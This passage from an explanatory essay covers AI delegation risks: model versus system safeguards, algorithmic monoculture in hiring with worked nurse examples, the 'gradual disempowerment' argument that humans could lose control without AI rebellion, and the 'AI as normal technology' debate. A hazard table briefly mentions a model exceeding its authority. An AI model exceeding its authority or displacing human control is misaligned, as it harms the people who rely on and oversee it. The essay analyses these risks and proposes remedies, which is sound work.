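The public learned of the earliest of these tests at least three months after it took place. Prompt disclosure matters to the victims and also to other developers, who may be running similar tests with the same weakness. Before the Moerdijk explosion, the changed catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, but the people who analysed the hazards at Moerdijk still believed the reaction was impossible.

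### Which hazards each approach can reach

| Hazard | What changing the model can do | What changing the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Content that is harmful in any context | Prevent much of it at the source | Detect and remove some of what gets through |
| Misuse made up of innocent-looking requests | Little, without refusing many legitimate requests | Block the harmful step, for example with an email scanner |
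| A model that exceeds its authority | Make this rarer for every user | Limit the damage and stop some attempts |
| Correct parts that are dangerous in combination | Help only if the model recognises the danger and stops | Change how the parts interact |
| Safeguards that weaken over time | Little | Prevent it, if someone measures the safeguards and can restore them |

The table gives neither approach priority in general. A hospital buying a referral agent can't retrain the model, so it has to work mainly on the system. The developer can work on both the model and the system, but it can't see whether each hospital gives its nurse enough time to read the letters. The developer should therefore tell the hospital where the model tends to go wrong, and the hospital should tell the developer about errors that appear only in use.

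A hazard analysis can't include a combination of events that nobody has thought of, and a model may not recognise it as dangerous. Limits such as a delay before an irreversible action, or a cap on how many bookings the agent can change in an hour, are more useful here because they don't depend on foreseeing the problem. But they protect only the organisation that adopts them. Ten hospitals could each have a well-behaved agent and a careful nurse, and still cause trouble if all ten agents responded to the same shortage of specialists in the same way.

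## What happens when many people and institutions delegate at once?

If ten hospitals' agents all respond to a shortage in the same way, it may be because the hospitals all bought the same agent. Each hospital may have chosen well, because that agent made the fewest mistakes. Sensible individual choices can still produce a bad collective result, since a tool's benefit to one hospital depends partly on who else uses it.

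### Mistakes in common

Suppose 1,000 qualified nurses each apply to ten hospitals, and every hospital wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the hospitals make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular nurse is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same screening tool, they reject the same 100 nurses.

The hospitals make 10,000 decisions and 1,000 mistakes whether or not they share a tool. If their mistakes are independent, the average nurse is wrongly rejected once and can still work somewhere. With the shared tool, 100 nurses are wrongly rejected ten times each and the other 900 never are. An auditor who checked each hospital separately would find the same 10 per cent error rate in both cases. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the second pattern outcome homogenisation.

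Real employers probably fall in between. Rival tools may learn from similar records or rely on the same standardised test. Suppose every tool wrongly rejects the 5 per cent of nurses who have had a long career break, and makes its other mistakes independently. All ten hospitals then turn away the same 50 nurses, even if no two hospitals use the same product.

Sharing a tool does let the supplier correct a mistake for all ten hospitals at once. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a nurse rejected by all ten may well blame herself rather than the tool.

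### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People often compare it to a single crop that one disease could wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, and that employers who use the same algorithm can themselves end up worse off.

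In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither knows how much in advance. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms an identical ranking. The firms then hire in random order. Each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates always accept.

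An invented example shows what can go wrong when institutions share a tool. Two hospitals are choosing from three nurses, one outstanding and two equally weak. Each hospital's own reviewer ranks the outstanding nurse first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The shared tool is more accurate, ranking that nurse first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and third 15 per cent.

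If both hospitals use the tool, they hire its top two choices, so one of them gets the outstanding nurse 85 per cent of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the hospital that chooses first gets her 60 per cent of the time. When it misses her, the other hospital has a fresh chance, because its reviewer ranks her above the other remaining nurse 70 per cent of the time:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88

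| What the hospitals use | First hospital's chance of hiring her, per cent | Second hospital's chance, per cent | Chance that either does, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both use their own reviewers | 44 | 44 | 88 |
| The first uses the tool, the second its own reviewer | 50.5 | 40.5 | 91 |
| Both use the tool | 42.5 | 42.5 | 85 |

Each hospital improves its own chances by choosing the tool, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it and end up with a 42.5 per cent chance instead of 44, because the gain in accuracy does not make up for the loss of a second opinion.

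Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey. They prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

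The losses in their examples are small. With two firms, the loss from sharing the algorithm was about 4 per cent in one case, and with three firms the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Everyone is better off if the algorithm is much more accurate than human evaluators, but if it is only slightly more accurate, one firm may prefer to keep its human evaluator. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

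Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if each firm makes the best choice for itself given what the others do, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and tools. They find this reassuring, but firms might not, because the result still allows a loss of up to half the possible value.

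Their guarantee also requires rankings that are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A tool that consistently underrates nurses with career breaks violates this condition, and without it the loss has no upper limit. Both papers measure only what firms gain from the people they hire, not the harm to a good nurse whom every hospital rejects, which may be the more serious problem. Both also rely on mathematical models, which can't show how often any of this happens in real hiring.

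### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies and argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or even malfunctioning. In this scenario, companies, government departments and individuals each hand over work because AI does it better or more cheaply, and those who refuse are outcompeted by those who don't. The argument has six premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

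| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but not automatically | Strong, since they have sometimes served people very badly |
| They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation | Good historical evidence, mainly about states |
| If AI replaces that work, institutions will serve people less well | Indirect, from states that live on oil revenue |
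| Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Some, from algorithms that make online content more addictive |
| Trouble in one system spreads to the others | Good evidence that it can spread, but none of a continuing spiral |
| The process ends with people unable to command resources or influence events | Conjecture |

In their economic argument, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output and that about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Companies therefore mostly make things for wage earners. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable but lose influence or, in the worst case, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy.

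Governments, too, depend on people for taxes, and on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. The best evidence that this dependence matters comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to respond less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, however, and nobody has yet observed a state that doesn't need its people at all.

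The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that very harmful beliefs used to be self-limiting, because communities that adopted them tended to fail, but that AI systems could sustain such beliefs without human followers. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their accounts became training data, and other companies' models can now easily imitate it. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but in this case it passed through human writing and did little harm. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models with writing and print. Print had large and sometimes violent effects, including a part in the French Revolution, but people still wrote and read what was printed.

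The fifth premise strengthens the argument by explaining why an obvious remedy might fail. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend for their living on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. This is a real risk, though the argument assumes that people who can still vote wouldn't do so to protect their income.

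*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that accounts of this kind also assume uninterrupted AI progress. An interruption might delay the process more than prevent it, since much of the delegation could go ahead with existing AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that safety isn't a property of the model alone, expect people to keep much more control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it, not that those effects will be small. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

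They divide that process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. That took decades because factories gained little from electric motors until they reorganised around them, a reason any socio-technical designer would recognise.

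Later in 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology replied to critics. It said that the quality of a new model shouldn't win or lose its view any supporters, because that view predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly. It also distinguished having access to a tool from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. In an American survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. These figures were evidence against the claim that everyone had already adopted AI, but they are too old to show how people use it now.

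Critics have challenged both halves of the thesis. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* doubts that "normal" is the right word for a world in which chief executives leave many of their decisions to AI.

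The last objection comes closest to the worry about gradual disempowerment. Slow adoption doesn't answer that worry, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect a slow process. Slowness helps only if people use the time to change course, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't promise that people will. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and concede that all of it may be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

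A stronger objection concerns competition, which Kulveit and colleagues rely on to explain why nobody can hold back. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people invoke "competitive pressures" too quickly and overlook the court cases, regulations, old computer systems and political opposition that slow adoption. In the example, competition drove both hospitals to the shared tool only because nothing stood in their way.

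### How far firms had gone by 2026

The data from early 2026 mostly fit the slow view. According to the newsletter Exponential View (2026), a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that adoption was still shallow at most firms, although 70 per cent claimed to use AI. The same newsletter quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity rose by roughly 2.7 per cent, which he takes as a sign that earlier investment in AI is starting to pay off. He may be right, but productivity changes for many reasons, and we can't tell from a single figure whether AI caused the rise.

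Averages also hide the firms that delegate most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents write whole files. By May 2026, the company says, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged. That is Anthropic's own count, and in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) stress how much such claims need independent evaluation. Even so, a company that builds AI may be a better guide than the average firm to what other software firms will do.

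Using more AI doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer people. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. The clinic clearly still relies heavily on radiologists, though it might have hired even more without AI, and one employer can't show how AI affects staffing in general.

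None of these figures measures who makes the important decisions, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues most. They propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Either would test their argument much better than the number of firms with an AI subscription.

### Remedies for a whole society

The two camps agree on more policy than their forecasts suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own and supports independent audits. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI transforming the world very quickly. The legal review site Jotwell adds that the normal-technology thesis is no argument against laws on harms that AI already causes.

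Governments could also limit what AI may decide or own, or tax its profits to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mainly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by avoiding it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI on its own may lose influence to one that doesn't. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

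A more modest aim is for firms to use different systems, but the hiring example shows why they may not do so by themselves. If one of the two hospitals gave up the tool, the chance that either hired the outstanding nurse would rise from 85 to 91 per cent. But that hospital's chance of hiring her would fall by two percentage points while its rival's rose by eight, so it would need compensation, or a rule that applied to both, to give up the tool.

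It would be better to use two tools that are each as accurate as the first but make independent mistakes. The chance would then be about 93 per cent, so the benefit comes from independence, not from having a person do the ranking. But independence is hard to get when suppliers train their tools on similar data. Diversity can also add faults, as it did in NASA's flight software.

Workers can take part in decisions at this scale through unions and legislation. Norway's law on job quality and Sweden's hundreds of projects show that these methods can spread participation well beyond a single factory, though neither country's experience was a test of AI. Participation at one hospital achieves less when the supplier sells the same agent to a hundred others. The Technology and Society editorial on self-organising systems called for people's involvement to have a "perceptible impact", but nurses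 at one hospital can hardly have such an impact unless staff at many hospitals bargain with the supplier together. Unions represent people who have jobs, so they may do little for applicants whom a shared tool rejects.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunals overturned individual debts, but the department kept the rule behind them. The right to contest decisions worked for some people and still was not enough. When one system makes thousands of similar decisions, a successful challenge to one should trigger a review of all of them. The people with the strongest cases may not know they have one. For example, a nurse rejected by ten hospitals sees ten separate decisions, even if the same system made them all.

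In a small test of whether delegation can be reversed, the Norwegian colonoscopy doctors did about as well after losing their AI as before they got it. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that over a longer period, people may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, sometimes before AI can do it.

Reversing delegation is also much easier for one organisation than for all of them at once. A hospital whose rostering agent fails can borrow two experienced schedulers from its neighbours. If the agents at ten hospitals fail together, the hospitals need 20 schedulers, and there may be nobody to borrow. They could share a small reserve team, which would be cheaper than ten separate ones, but if they all use the same agent, they may all need the team at the same time.
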